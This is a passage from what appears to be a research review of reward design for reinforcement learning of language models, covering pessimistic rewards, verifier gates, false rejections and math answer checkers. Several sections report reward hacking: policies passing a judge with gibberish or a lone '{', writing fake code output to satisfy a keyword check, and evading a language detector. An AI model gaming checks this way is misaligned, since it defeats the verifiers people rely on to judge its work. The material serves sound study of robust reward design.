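| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 21.0% | 40.4% | 47.0% | 60.0% |
| Summaries, Qwen 1.5B | 66.9% | 78.3% | 58.1% | 66.0% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 63.6% | 50.0%* | 69.1%* | 72.0% |
| Summaries, Qwen 3B | 89.9% | 63.1%* | 90.0%* | 91.2% |
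| AlpacaFarm, Qwen 1.5B | 26.9% | 31.3%* | 36.0% | 48.6% |
| AlpacaFarm, Qwen 3B | 42.3% | 43.8%* | 48.6% | 50.8% |

BSPO raised the win rate on Qwen 1.5B from the starting model's 27.3 per cent to 78.3 per cent, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that pessimism keeps a policy close to where it started. By the formula above, its KL distance from the starting model must be at least 0.56. For AdvPO on Qwen 3B summaries, the minimum is 0.65. The true distances are probably much larger, since a policy can change in many ways that do not affect its win rate. BSPO's other results are mixed, and it ended below the starting model on both AlpacaFarm tests.

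The most direct claim about distance comes from Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*. Their method, pessimistic reward fine-tuning (PET), makes the reward model itself cautious and then removes the KL penalty. It first trains a reward model in the usual way. It then repeatedly lets that model pick its favourite among n sampled answers and adjusts the model to minimise

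(average score of the favourites − average score of a reference policy's answers) + c · misfit

This method resembles the pessimistic version of VPO. It has the same kind of misfit term, here with weight c, but uses best-of-n selection instead of a policy under a KL penalty. Training lowers the scores of the selected responses unless the comparisons support those scores. In the last step, ordinary reinforcement learning maximises the new reward with no constraint on the policy.

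On Reddit summaries, PET raised the win rate of best-of-n answers against human-written ones from 32.0 to 39.2 per cent. Xu and colleagues report that the policy from the last step matched or outperformed leading methods, despite a high KL divergence from the data. On film reviews, where they could compute the true reward, the policy scored well above the alternatives. These results suggest that a very pessimistic reward does not necessarily keep a policy near its reference model.

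However, a high KL divergence does not show that the policy discovered new kinds of answers. PET's theoretical guarantee only compares the policy with policies that the dataset covers. PET can also lower the score of an unusual correct answer if no comparisons support that score, just as it lowers the score of a reward hack.

Miao and colleagues likewise object that a KL penalty restricts the policy token by token. Their own penalty applies to unusual features, so an answer can use very different words without being penalized if its features remain ordinary. This gives the policy more freedom in how it phrases an answer, but less freedom to produce content that is unusual for the reward model. They found that adding this penalty improved win rates as judged by GPT-4.

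Another ensemble method can make an unusual answer unlikely because a single policy gives it a low probability. Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, split the preference data into separate parts and train one policy on each. Apart from a correction that puts the policies on a common scale, the combined policy gives each answer the lowest probability that any of them gives it, then rescales the results to sum to one. If four policies give an unusual answer a probability of 10 per cent and the fifth gives it 0.1 per cent, the combined policy uses 0.1 per cent before rescaling. The method still improved consistently on DPO in models with 7 to 34 billion parameters. Barla and colleagues recommend the smallest ensemble that is reliably pessimistic, because adding more policies increases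 caution without a matching benefit.

### Was variety ever measured?

Coste et al., Eisenstein et al. and Ono et al. measured quality, KL distance and, in some cases, disagreement between reward models. None of them measured how the variety of answers to the same prompt changed with the uncertainty penalty.

The closest measurement of lost variety comes from Eisenstein and colleagues, who found that lists, once uncommon, rose to half of all answers. The policy had probably lost some variety. But policies trained with three of the five individual reward models produced about the same share of lists as the policy trained with the ensemble. The likely cause is a bias toward lists that the reward models shared, and the experiment offers no evidence that pessimism made the loss of variety worse.

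The printed samples do not support a simple link between caution and dullness either. In Coste and colleagues' examples, the policy trained on a single reward model was repetitive. When asked for the airport nearest Seattle, it repeatedly wrote that the airport was a major hub, while the cautious policies gave more varied descriptions. In Ono and colleagues' example, however, uncertainty weighting produced the repeated "help". Both examples show repetition within one answer, so they reveal little about how much separate answers would differ.

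The claim that uncertainty penalties make a policy bland is therefore an inference. The formula for the best policy favours answers with a small σ, and Coste and colleagues confirmed that a penalised policy avoids disputed answers, but no one has tested how many of those answers were both good and unusual. A penalty could increase variety if it stopped the policy from using the same hack everywhere.

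A direct test would train policies with several values of λ and the same KL penalty, then sample many answers to each prompt. Researchers could group the answers by meaning and count the groups that the gold model rates as good. They would also need to track some rare good answers from the starting model, because a policy can keep several common kinds of answer while losing all the rare ones.

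## How a reject-by-default gate changes what the policy learns

Unlike an uncertainty penalty, a fail-closed gate multiplies an answer's score by either 1 or 0:

reward = g × s

where s is the score the answer would otherwise earn, and g is 1 if the check accepts the answer and 0 in every other case. With a pass-or-fail verifier, s is always 1 and the gate is the whole reward.

g is 0 for wrong answers and timeouts, and if the checker cannot find a final answer or a language model acting as judge is less confident than the designer requires. Tasks without an answer key often use a *rubric*, a list of yes-or-no requirements, and missing one item can also make g 0. The method in *Gradients Know What Outcomes Don't* (2026) gives no reward to an answer without the required layout, even if its number is right, because its designers consider such an answer suspect.

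### Several gates in a row

Suppose an answer must pass five gates, and each wrongly rejects 10 per cent of good answers. If the errors are independent, about 59 per cent of good answers pass (0.9⁵). If all five gates reject the same good answers, 90 per cent pass.

Designers accept this loss because wrong answers compound too. Five independent gates that each let through 30 per cent of wrong answers together let through 0.2 per cent. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) uses the same arithmetic for repeated checks by a single model, which judged each chain of reasoning three times. If one check rejects 10 per cent of correct answers and accepts 20 per cent of wrong ones, three independent checks give:

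| Rule | Correct answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| All three must pass | 27.1% | 0.8% |
| At least two must pass | 2.8% | 10.4% |
| At least one must pass | 0.1% | 48.8% |

### One rejected answer in a group of eight

In an example GRPO group of eight answers, four are correct and accepted, three are wrong, and one is correct but rejected because the checker could not parse it. The table gives the advantages under four ways of treating that last answer.

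| Treatment of the unparsed answer | Accepted answers | Wrong answers | Unparsed correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise it as correct | +0.77 | −1.29 | +0.77 |
| Give it 0 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| Give it 0.5 | +0.94 | −1.21 | −0.13 |
| Drop it from the group | +0.87 | −1.15 | no push |

If the correct answer gets a reward of 0, training pushes it down exactly as hard as the wrong ones. Half credit still pushes it down slightly, because 0.5 is below the group's average of 0.56. Dropping the answer from the group removes this push, but the answer still becomes less likely relative to the accepted answers, which each get an advantage of +0.87.

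A designer can drop doubtful answers only if the gate marks them separately from rejected ones. This is easy for timeouts and parse failures, but impossible when a checker returns a wrong verdict with no sign of doubt. Dropping answers also doesn't always help. Gupta and Joshi report that leaving out answers that hit the length limit improved training when the limit was short but not when it was long.

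If the gate rejects all eight answers, the group gives no learning signal because all the rewards are equal. Strict gates make this more common. A policy that is right 10 per cent of the time gets no correct answer in 43 per cent of groups of eight. If its correct answers must also pass the five gates above, and no wrong answer passes, every answer is rejected in 61 per cent of groups. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical account of training language models, warns that a gate can stop learning altogether if the task is hard enough. It recommends first training on worked examples, giving partial credit or starting with easier tasks.

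An all-rejected group is wasteful because it gives no training signal, but it does less harm to an unusual correct answer than a mixed group, where training makes that answer less likely. Some replacements for the missing signal are worse. *JURY-RL* (2026) considers rewarding the majority answer when a proof checker cannot reach a verdict. This would give seven matching answers +0.38 each and the one different answer −2.65, and the paper warns that it punishes exploration and leads to a collapse in variety. *VeriGate* (2026) scores individual reasoning steps, but only in groups where the verifier rejects every answer. Gupta and Joshi report that this avoided the reward hacking that occurred when the step scores were the main reward.

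### Random errors and the size of the signal

The simplest theory of verifier error assumes that mistakes are random, so every correct answer has the same chance of rejection and every wrong answer the same chance of acceptance. A correct answer then earns on average 1 minus the false-rejection rate, and a wrong one earns the false-acceptance rate. The difference between them is

J = 1 − false-acceptance rate − false-rejection rate

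This quantity, called Youden's index, is 1 for a perfect verifier and 0 for one that accepts right and wrong answers equally often.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what GRPO does with such a verifier. In their simplest model, the probability p of a wrong answer changes at the rate

−η · (J/σ) · [p(1 − p)]²

where η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Since J is the only factor that can be negative, its sign alone determines the direction of learning. If J is positive, errors slow training but do not change where it ends, which is the "rate, not fate" of their argument. At J = 0.5 they expect training to need roughly twice as many steps.

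To test this, they trained Qwen2.5-3B on about 10,000 Python problems and flipped the test results at random. Before training, the model solved 12.8 per cent of the held-out problems. The table shows accuracy after two passes through the training problems, averaged over five runs.

| J | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
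| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

Learning changed direction where the theory predicts. A model trained with a verifier that rejected 70 per cent of correct solutions still improved, although the runs were too short to show whether it would eventually have matched one trained with the perfect verifier.

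At J = 0.3, false rejections did less damage than false acceptances. Rad and colleagues connect this to their result that, late in training, errors die out faster when there are no false rejections, but that result would favour false acceptances. Their formula offers a better explanation. At the starting accuracy of 12.8 per cent, σ is 0.19 with only false rejections and 0.44 with only false acceptances, so the policy learns about 2.3 times as fast with the strict verifier. The formula assumes large groups. In groups of eight, many of which are all rejected, the advantage shrinks to about 1.25 times. The two speeds are equal when the policy is right half the time, and above that accuracy it learns faster with the lenient verifier. Strictness therefore does the least harm on problems the policy usually gets wrong, as long as the verifier's errors are random.

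J also has limits as a predictor. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30 per cent of rewards were flipped, although J was still 0.4. Under a KL penalty, random errors can lower accuracy however long training lasts, because the best policy multiplies the odds of a correct answer by exp(J/β) instead of exp(1/β). In the earlier example, where a correct answer has a reference probability of 1 per cent and β = 0.2, lowering J from 1 to 0.5 cuts the answer's probability under the best policy from 60 to 11 per cent.

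### What an average rejection rate hides

Real checkers reject some forms of correct answer more often than others. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) describes audits of mathematics checkers in which false rejections were concentrated in a few forms, such as particular spacing or notation. It also cites evidence that rule-based checkers reject more correct answers as the policy gets stronger, because stronger models write correct answers in more varied forms.

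Suppose a gate rejects 5 per cent of conventional correct answers and 60 per cent of unusual ones, and 5 per cent of correct answers are unusual. The overall false-rejection rate is

0.95 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.60 = 7.75 per cent

If the gate accepts no wrong answers, J is high, at 0.92, even though a conventional correct answer earns 0.95 on average and an unusual correct one earns only 0.40.

*Replicator dynamics*, a model borrowed from evolutionary biology, shows what this difference does over time. Each kind of answer grows or shrinks at a rate equal to its average reward minus the policy's average reward. The log-odds between two kinds therefore change at the difference in their rewards, and the log-odds of unusual against conventional answers fall by 0.55 per unit of training time. Starting from a policy that is right 20 per cent of the time, the model gives:

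| Training time | Accuracy | Probability of an unusual correct answer | Unusual share of correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 1.00% | 5% |
| 1.2 | 43% | 1.15% | 2.7% |
| 5 | 96% | 0.32% | 0.3% |
| 10 | 99.97% | 0.02% | 0.02% |

Unusual answers become slightly more common at first, because even a 40 per cent chance of reward beats the policy's early average. They start to decline once that average passes 0.40. With equal rejection rates, their share of correct answers would have stayed at 5 per cent. (This model leaves out the extra reinforcement that GRPO gives to common answers.)

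The verifier also appears to improve as the unusual answers disappear. Its false-rejection rate on the policy's current answers falls from 7.75 per cent to about 5.2 per cent at time 5, because by then the policy writes few answers of the kind the gate rejects. Accuracy and measured verifier quality both rise while the policy loses a valid kind of solution.

A KL penalty does not prevent the loss. An answer that the gate rejects 60 per cent of the time has an average reward of 0.40, and the best policy weights it by that average. At β = 0.1, the odds against the unusual kind of answer rise from 19 to 1 in the reference model to about 4,600 to 1 in the best policy.

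Nor does correcting for the average error rate. If a designer knows the error rates, the corrected reward

(observed reward − false-acceptance rate) / J

equals the true reward on average. In the example, using the overall J of 0.92 would raise the reward of every accepted answer from 1 to 1.08, whatever its kind. The unusual answers would then fall behind slightly faster, by 0.60 per unit of time. To treat both kinds equally, an accepted conventional answer would have to earn 1.05 and an accepted unusual one 2.5, which requires knowing the rejection rate of each kind. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) likewise concludes, from code tests that accept too much, that averages are too coarse for checking rewards.

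### Rejections that a policy can avoid

The most direct experiment on this kind of error gives some reason for optimism. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), Egashira, Vero and colleagues trained two open models on sums of decimal numbers. Training with a perfect verifier raised accuracy from about 20 to 90 per cent. The researchers then made the verifier reject every correct answer that contained a common piece of mathematical formatting. Training was slower, but the models learned to avoid the formatting and finished about as accurate as with the perfect verifier.

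A far harsher gate rejected every answer in English, so almost all correct answers failed at the start. Both models still learned to pass it. Qwen answered in Chinese, while OLMo, an open model from a different developer, inserted repetitive English words that kept the language detector from recognizing its answers as English.

Both models could change the form of an answer without changing the arithmetic. Similarly, if a checker rejects a correct proof because of its notation, the policy can keep the proof and change the notation. But if the checker rejects an unfamiliar method of proof, the policy can avoid rejection only by giving up the method. Accuracy would recover in both cases, so the recovery that Egashira and colleagues measured does not show that unusual methods survive. They also note a case where the policy cannot avoid rejection, because the verifier rejects every answer from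 a whole subject area. The model then receives no useful signal in that area and cannot improve.

The English experiment also depended on exploration. The models occasionally produced text that passed the language check, and training reinforced it. A policy that had already narrowed to one way of answering would not have found such text.

### Why designers fail closed

False acceptances can teach a model the wrong behaviour, which is much worse than slowing its training. When Egashira and colleagues accepted any answer containing the word "python", the model learned to write Python-like code followed by an invented output. According to Gupta and Joshi, its accuracy fell to 0.6 per cent, compared with 85.6 per cent under a perfect verifier. Accuracy was 64.3 per cent when any answer containing "Certainly" was accepted, because the model could add the word and still do the sum.

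In both cases, training pushed the policy toward answers that the verifier got wrong. False rejections push it away from such answers, so these errors tend to become less frequent during training. The harm comes from what the policy stops producing as it learns to avoid rejection.

False acceptances also cost more in a milder test with random errors. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) trained a model of 1.5 billion parameters with GRPO and measured average accuracy and pass@32 on six benchmarks:

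| Verifier | Average accuracy | Pass@32 |
|---|---|---|
| No added errors | 48.4% | 70.1% |
| Rejects 10% of correct answers | 47.8% | 69.3% |
| Accepts 10% of wrong answers | 46.8% | 67.7% |

Here false acceptances also hurt pass@32 more than false rejections did, so leniency did not help the policy solve more problems over many attempts. However, the errors were random rather than concentrated on unusual solutions.

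Partial credit can also undo a strict check. *Joint Optimization of Tool Creation and Use for Large Language Model Agents* (2026) describes a reward that added a judge's score to a verifier's. If the judge gave a broken program 0.4 and the judge's score had a weight of 0.5, the program earned 0.2 even though the verifier had given it zero. In a group with several working programs, 0.2 is below average, so training still makes the broken program less likely. But if the other seven programs in the group earn nothing, GRPO's scaling gives the broken one an advantage of +2.65, the same as if it had earned a full reward. The paper suggests using the judge only to rank programs that pass the verifier.

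*What Broke & Why* reports a similar fix. A model rewarded for desirable behaviours as well as correct answers learned to raise its total reward while its answers got worse. Rewarding the behaviours only when the answer was correct stopped this. The gate worked because the correctness score allowed partial credit and was above zero for a fair share of answers.

False acceptances are also hard to remove later. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that even a complete record of training, with every prompt, answer, verdict and gradient, cannot guarantee a way to make accepted errors rarer without also losing correct answers. If a verifier accepts answers A and B but only one is correct, the record is the same whichever it is, and more data from the same verifier does not help. A rule that keeps A and suppresses B would therefore keep the error whenever B is the correct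 answer.

Information from outside the verifier can correct what the policy learns. In one experiment, Qwen2-0.5B had to replace a sequence of digits, but the verifier checked only the last two. Each prompt included a hint with the right final pair and a wrong beginning. After GRPO training, the verifier accepted 99.4 per cent of answers, but only 2.2 per cent were correct. Moya and colleagues then checked whether accepted answers were actually correct and used the results to steer training away from the errors. Correctness reached 97.2 per cent when they audited every accepted answer and 95.2 per cent when they audited a quarter.

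The theorem supports keeping wrong answers out in the first place, but it assumes that the verifier never rejects a correct one. If it sometimes does, the swap between A and B works just as well for two rejected answers, and the record cannot show which rejections were mistakes. Moya and colleagues explain what else changes:

correct answers = accepted answers − accepted errors + rejected correct answers

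Suppose accepted correct answers rise from 30 to 35 per cent of the policy's output while rejected correct answers fall from 10 to 2 per cent. The policy looks better by every measure the verifier supplies, but its share of correct answers has fallen from 40 to 37 per cent. Auditing only accepted answers would miss this, so designers who use a reject-by-default gate should also audit some rejected answers.

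### Scoring doubt instead of rejecting it

Using a judge's confidence directly as the reward removes the cut-off but keeps the judge's bias. If a judge gives unusual correct answers a confidence of 0.4, a gate that requires 0.5 rejects all of them, while this soft reward gives each one 0.4. On average, that is no better for unusual answers than a gate that rejects them 60 per cent of the time.

Giving extra weight to the answers a verifier approves can make even a weak verifier useful. Gupta and Joshi describe a method that trains a model on the majority answer among its own attempts, with approved attempts counting for more in the vote. Only 25 to 39 per cent of the verifier's approvals were right, yet the weighting beat a plain majority vote in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark. Discarding the attempts that the same verifier rejected made results worse.

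*Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) compares soft and hard gates on a reward for short answers. Multiplying that reward by the task score acts as a hard gate when the score is either 0 or 1, but when the score can take values in between, the reward shrinks gradually as the score falls. With a learned reward model, multiplication shortened the answers without lowering the task score. Hard gates at several thresholds led to lower scores and answers that were too short.

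Another option is to apply the gate to a whole group. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Direct Reasoning Optimization*, trained models on open-ended tasks such as revising paragraphs of scientific papers. Their main reward measures how likely a piece of reasoning makes a reference answer. Their rubric gate drops a group, with no reward or penalty for any of its answers, unless the group meets two conditions:

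- At least one answer satisfies each rubric item.
- Each answer in the top quarter by reward satisfies at least 60 per cent of the items.

This is more lenient than requiring every answer to pass every item. Suppose a group has eight good answers, the rubric has five items, and the judge wrongly fails each item 10 per cent of the time. Only 59 per cent of the answers would pass all five items, but the group would pass about 98 per cent of the time.

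The gate raised the trained model's win rate against its starting model from 57.8 to 61.6 per cent on paragraph revision and from 54.2 to 56.1 per cent on medical questions. Using the rubric as the reward instead gave win rates of 55.9 and 53.4 per cent. The gate mainly removed groups in which every answer was poor, for example because the model had stopped revising the paragraph. One unusual answer that misses a rubric item will rarely cause the gate to drop its group, though the main reward still favours reasoning that leads to the reference answer.

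### Sending rejections to a second judge

A designer can also keep a strict check that takes little compute and send only its rejections to a better judge. In the earlier example, where the policy is right 20 per cent of the time, about one rejection in 136 is an unusual correct answer. Human reviewers would have to read many wrong answers to find each one, so the second judge is usually another model.

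Large language models could spot false rejections but were too slow and expensive to run throughout training, so *TinyV* (2025) trains a small model to do it. Its developers collected 638,000 labelled answers, some real and some artificially generated, and trained the model on a balanced sample of 159,000. Gupta and Joshi report that it improved results by 2.6 to 2.8 points and made each training step 6 per cent slower, but its false-acceptance rate is unreported.

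That missing rate matters most on hard problems. Suppose the first check rejects 10 per cent of correct answers and never accepts a wrong one. The second judge reviews the rejected answers and accepts four-fifths of the correct ones, but also 5 per cent of the wrong ones. This raises J from 0.90 to 0.93. The share of rewarded answers that are wrong is now 17 per cent if the policy is right 20 per cent of the time, and 49 per cent if it is right 5 per cent of the time. Training can tolerate this if the errors are random, but the policy can also learn to exploit the second judge.

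A designer can instead use the second judge to estimate how often the first check is wrong. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) proposes an adjustment to the training updates that needs only the false-rejection rate. Gupta and Joshi explain that sending about 10 per cent of rejections to a small verifier is enough to estimate this rate. In a test where the chance of false rejection depended on an answer's format, the adjustment raised the score from 20.4 to 31.2. With real verifiers, it scored 1.2 to 2.8 points higher than a rule-based reward. An adjustment based on one overall rate recovers lost signal, but restoring the balance between conventional and unusual answers requires a separate estimate for each.

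### Learning only from rejections

Some checks are much more reliable when they reject than when they accept. A program that fails a valid test is wrong, but one that passes a few tests may still have bugs. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2026) therefore lowers the probability of rejected answers and never directly rewards accepted ones.

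The NOPO method has two safeguards. It weights each group's updates by the share of its answers that the check accepted, so a group with no accepted answers has no effect. It also pushes less hard on an answer that is already less likely than under the reference model. With the strength setting at 1, an answer at a tenth of its reference probability receives 18 per cent of the push it would receive at its reference probability.

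NOPO raised average pass@16 on code, logic and mathematics from 46.9 to 52.9 per cent for Qwen3-4B and from 44.9 to 52.1 per cent for Qwen3-8B. GRPO with the same checks reached 48.9 per cent for the 4B model and 48.3 per cent for the 8B model. On the mathematics benchmark, GRPO did slightly better than NOPO with the larger model, at 77.0 against 76.5 per cent. Overall, this is good evidence that a policy can find more solutions when training does not reinforce every answer that passes an incomplete check.

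The method relies on a measure of reliability that can mislead when correct answers are rare. Xu, He and colleagues measure the share of rejected answers that are wrong, which was 96 to 97 per cent when a language model checked its own mathematics. Suppose only 5 per cent of a policy's answers are correct, and a gate rejects 60 per cent of the correct answers and all of the wrong ones. Its rejections are still right 97 per cent of the time, because nearly all the answers are wrong. NOPO would treat this gate as reliable and make most of the correct answers less likely, although more gently as they became rare. Before learning from rejections, a designer needs to know what share of correct answers the gate rejects, measured separately for the unusual ones.

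## Correct mathematical answers that checkers reject

Researchers have measured false rejections most thoroughly in mathematics. Training on math problems mostly relies on an *answer checker*, a program that extracts the final answer from a response and compares it with an answer key. These programs rarely accept a wrong answer, but they reject many correct ones that differ from the key only in form.

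### How often it happens

In the largest audit, *TinyV* had a reasoning model answer about 250,000 problems four times each and scored the answers with Prime Verifier, a widely used checker. The checker rejected 226,000 responses that gave a final answer in the required box. *TinyV* then had two other language models compare each of these with the answer key, and counted a response as correct only if both models approved it. By that count, 87,000 of the rejected responses, or 38.5 per cent, were correct. A manual review of 200 of them found one mistake.

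The 38.5 per cent is the share of the checker's rejections that were wrong, not the share of correct answers that it rejected. The model gave about a million answers. If the checker accepted nearly everything outside the 226,000, it rejected roughly 10 per cent of the correct answers. The true rate is somewhat higher, because some of the remaining responses had no boxed answer. The 38.5 per cent is so large partly because the model was usually right.

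In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) measured *recall*, the share of correct answers that a checker accepts. They tested three rule-based checkers on answers from a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model and used GPT-4o to judge which answers were correct.

| Source of questions | Verl checker | Qwen-Math checker | Hugging Face checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 92% | 95% | 95% |
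| DeepScaleR | 86% | 94% | 94% |
| ORZ-Math | 89% | 94% | 95% |
| Skywork-OR1 | 78% | 86% | 88% |
| General science | 35% | 58% | 47% |

At least 98 per cent of the answers these checkers accepted were correct. The first four rows are mathematics sets, of which Skywork-OR1 is the most challenging. The science questions cover fields such as physics and finance, where answers vary more in form. Two of the three checkers rejected more than half of the correct answers to these questions.

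Part of the problem is easy to fix. Gupta and Joshi describe an audit that tested four configurations of common checkers on rewritten answer keys, all mathematically identical to the originals. The best configuration accepted 95.2 per cent of the rewritten keys and the worst 53.8 per cent. In one configuration, spaces and punctuation caused 93 per cent of the failures on input that it should have handled. A designer could find many such errors before training by running the checker on rewritten keys.

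### Unusual forms and unusual methods

*TinyV* sorts the false rejections by cause. The most common was language, where the key or the answer contained words. For example, the model answered "odd" when the key was "Any odd number of participants". Formatting was second, such as a missing space, and notation was third, such as k < −5 where the key had the interval (−∞, −5). A few of the examples are debatable. A strict examiner might mark 85.71 wrong for a key of 600/7, so the 38.5 per cent figure depends a little on how much rounding one allows.

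None of these answers involves unusual mathematics. An answer checker checks only the final answer, so whether a correct solution passes depends on the form of its result, however novel the method. A high rejection rate is therefore weak evidence that a checker suppresses new methods.

The method can still affect the form of the result. In one example from Huang and colleagues, the problem is to count the points inside an n-sided polygon where two diagonals cross. The reference answer is C(n, 4), the number of ways to choose four corners. The checker rejected n(n−1)(n−2)(n−3)/24, which is the same number. A solution that picks four corners at a time would naturally end with the first expression, while one that counts crossings algebraically might end with the second. A policy whose answer was rejected this way could keep its method and change only the form of its final answer.

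Recall also falls as models get stronger. Averaged over two reasoning models in the same study, it was 92 per cent, well below the figure for weaker models. Huang and colleagues attribute this to complex problems, which only the stronger models solve and whose answers rules often fail to verify. If they are right, a policy that has just learned to solve harder problems will lose a larger share of its reward to wrongly rejected answers than before.

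### Judges without an answer key

The method matters more when a verifier reads the whole solution without an answer key. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested 15 language models in this role on 2,347 mathematics problems and about 2,100 questions on knowledge and reasoning. They divided the problems into four equal groups by difficulty, measured by how often the same 15 models solved each problem. Gupta and Joshi report that the verifiers wrongly rejected 49.0 per cent of correct responses in the hardest quarter and 0.6 per cent in the easiest.

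Verifiers without an answer key tend to solve the problem themselves and compare the results. On hard problems, their solutions are often wrong. In the hard set, 39.1 per cent of the false rejections contained such a mistake. This is worse than a formatting error, because the policy may then be able to avoid rejection only by giving the same wrong answer.

More capable verifiers do not help much on hard mathematics problems. As verifiers became more capable, their balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on correct and on wrong responses) levelled off at about 65 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

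These results come closest to showing that a gate rejects the successes a policy most needs to learn from. If a policy solves a hard problem 10 per cent of the time, rejecting 49 per cent of correct answers lowers the chance of at least one accepted correct answer in eight attempts from 57 to 34 per cent, assuming independent errors. But Zhou and colleagues did not train any policy on these verdicts. Difficulty also differs from novelty, since a correct answer to a hard problem may use a standard method.

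### What rejections do to training

*TinyV* trained two 7-billion-parameter models on 5,000 difficult problems with Prime Verifier's rewards, and had the stronger judges grade the same answers separately. Early in training, Prime Verifier found no correct answer among the eight attempts for 50 per cent of prompts, while the judges found none for 35 per cent. About three in ten of the prompts that gave the policy no learning signal should therefore have given it one. The gap narrowed later in training.

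After twelve passes through the problems, the checker had rejected at least one correct answer for 46.7 per cent of prompts with one model and 50.5 per cent with the other. *TinyV* attributes the growth in this share to the policies exploring answer formats that the checker does not recognise. That may be right, but the share is cumulative and would grow even if the policies never changed their formats. The share of sampled answers that were correct but rejected is more informative. It averaged about 20 per cent and stayed high throughout, so the policies did not learn to avoid these rejections.

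Rechecking rejected answers with a small trained judge model raised average scores by 2.6 and 2.8 points. Most of that gain came from one benchmark, HardVerify-Math, for which the researchers chose 250 problems with hard-to-check answers.

| Policy and benchmark | Checker alone | With second look |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, HardVerify-Math | 58.6% | 68.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, average of three others | 49.5% | 49.7% |
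| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, HardVerify-Math | 62.7% | 69.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, average of three others | 55.3% | 56.9% |

The checker was known to fail on the training problems for this comparison too, so the benefit would probably be smaller on an ordinary set of problems. But the researchers graded the other three benchmarks with the rule-based checker, which may have missed correct answers in forms that the policy had learned to use.

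Designers sometimes avoid the problem by training only on questions with simple answers. Qwen2.5-7B scored 53.0 per cent on HardVerify-Math after training on 5,000 such questions, lower than after training on hard-to-check questions with the faulty checker. The two sets of questions differ in other ways too, but the result suggests that leaving out hard-to-check questions can hurt performance more than checking them badly.

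Huang and colleagues added a second check by a different judge, a reasoning model of 1.5 billion parameters without special training. Average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks rose from 55.0 to 57.3 per cent, and training took 25.7 per cent longer. Training longer with the checker alone did not reach the same accuracy. In general science, where the checker rejected more than half of the correct answers, a judge trained for the task raised accuracy on a set of graduate-level questions from 41.4 to 45.0 per cent.

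Huang and colleagues fine-tuned another judge, which did better on labelled examples than it had before fine-tuning. During reinforcement learning, however, the policy learned that it could pass with a single "{" or a stretch of gibberish. The policy's accuracy on the science questions reached only 35.9 per cent, slightly below the 36.4 per cent before training. In a run on mathematics, a judge that gives its verdict without first writing out any reasoning resisted this kind of hacking. A designer should therefore test a second judge against nonsense answers as well as measuring its accuracy.

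### When the policy finds an accepted form

The controlled study by Egashira and colleagues is the best evidence that false rejections do little lasting damage. Their policies recovered even from the rule against answers in English described earlier, which at first rejected far more correct answers than any of the three rule-based checkers. The researchers could compute the true answer to every problem, so a faulty judge cannot explain the recovery. Their main comparisons gave similar results with two other training algorithms.

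Rejecting correct answers at random also mostly delayed learning, although Gupta and Joshi note that OLMo ended somewhat lower at a 50 per cent rejection rate. These runs show that a high false-rejection rate does not necessarily stop a policy from learning.

The policy can recover only if it occasionally samples a form the checker accepts. Each training step used 256 answers, and about 20 per cent were correct at the start. At that accuracy, 500 steps would yield about 25,600 correct answers. If one correct answer in a thousand had an accepted form, the policy would sample one about every 20 steps and could learn from it. If only one in a million did, the chance of sampling one in the whole run would be less than 3 per cent.

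A policy can also adapt to a checker more easily when the same answer form works on every problem. In the arithmetic runs by Egashira and colleagues, a single rule decided which answers passed, so a habit learned on one sum worked on the next. Ordinary answer keys may use an interval for one problem, an inequality for another and a phrase for a third, and the policy isn't shown which. This may explain why false rejections persisted in the *TinyV* runs, and why longer training did not make up for them in those of Huang and colleagues. An audit that Gupta and Joshi cite is consistent with this. It found that checker failures were correlated among eight answers to the same problem, with a coefficient of 0.53, though the problem's difficulty may account for some of that.

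A policy cannot avoid rejection if the verifier rejects every answer in a domain, such as chemistry questions with formulas it cannot parse. Egashira and colleagues did not test this case, and a policy might still improve at chemistry through what it learns from other subjects.

A gate that rejects a method can have the same effect on a single problem if the policy has no other way to solve it. Judges without an answer key could cause this, especially on hard problems, but neither Egashira and colleagues nor Zhou and colleagues tested whether policies still use unusual methods after training.

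### Estimating the rejection rate through appeals

The adjustment mentioned earlier, from *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, uses the TinyV judge to estimate ρ, the share of correct answers that the checker rejects. The judge reviews a random sample of rejected answers as "appeals". Suppose the checker accepts 400 of 1,000 answers, and the judge reviews 60 of the 600 rejected answers and approves 10. Then about 100 of the 600 were correct, so ρ is about 100/(400 + 100), or 20 per cent.

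Training then gives each accepted answer a weight of ρ and each rejected answer a weight of −(1 − ρ), here +0.2 and −0.8. A correct answer passes with probability 1 − ρ, so its average weight is

(1 − ρ) · ρ − ρ · (1 − ρ) = 0

If the checker never accepts a wrong answer, every wrong answer has the weight −(1 − ρ). On average, training therefore lowers the probability of only the wrong answers, and the correct answers gain the probability that the wrong ones lose.

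The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks. In the middle column, every answer that the judge approved on appeal earned a reward. In the last column, the appeals served only to estimate ρ.

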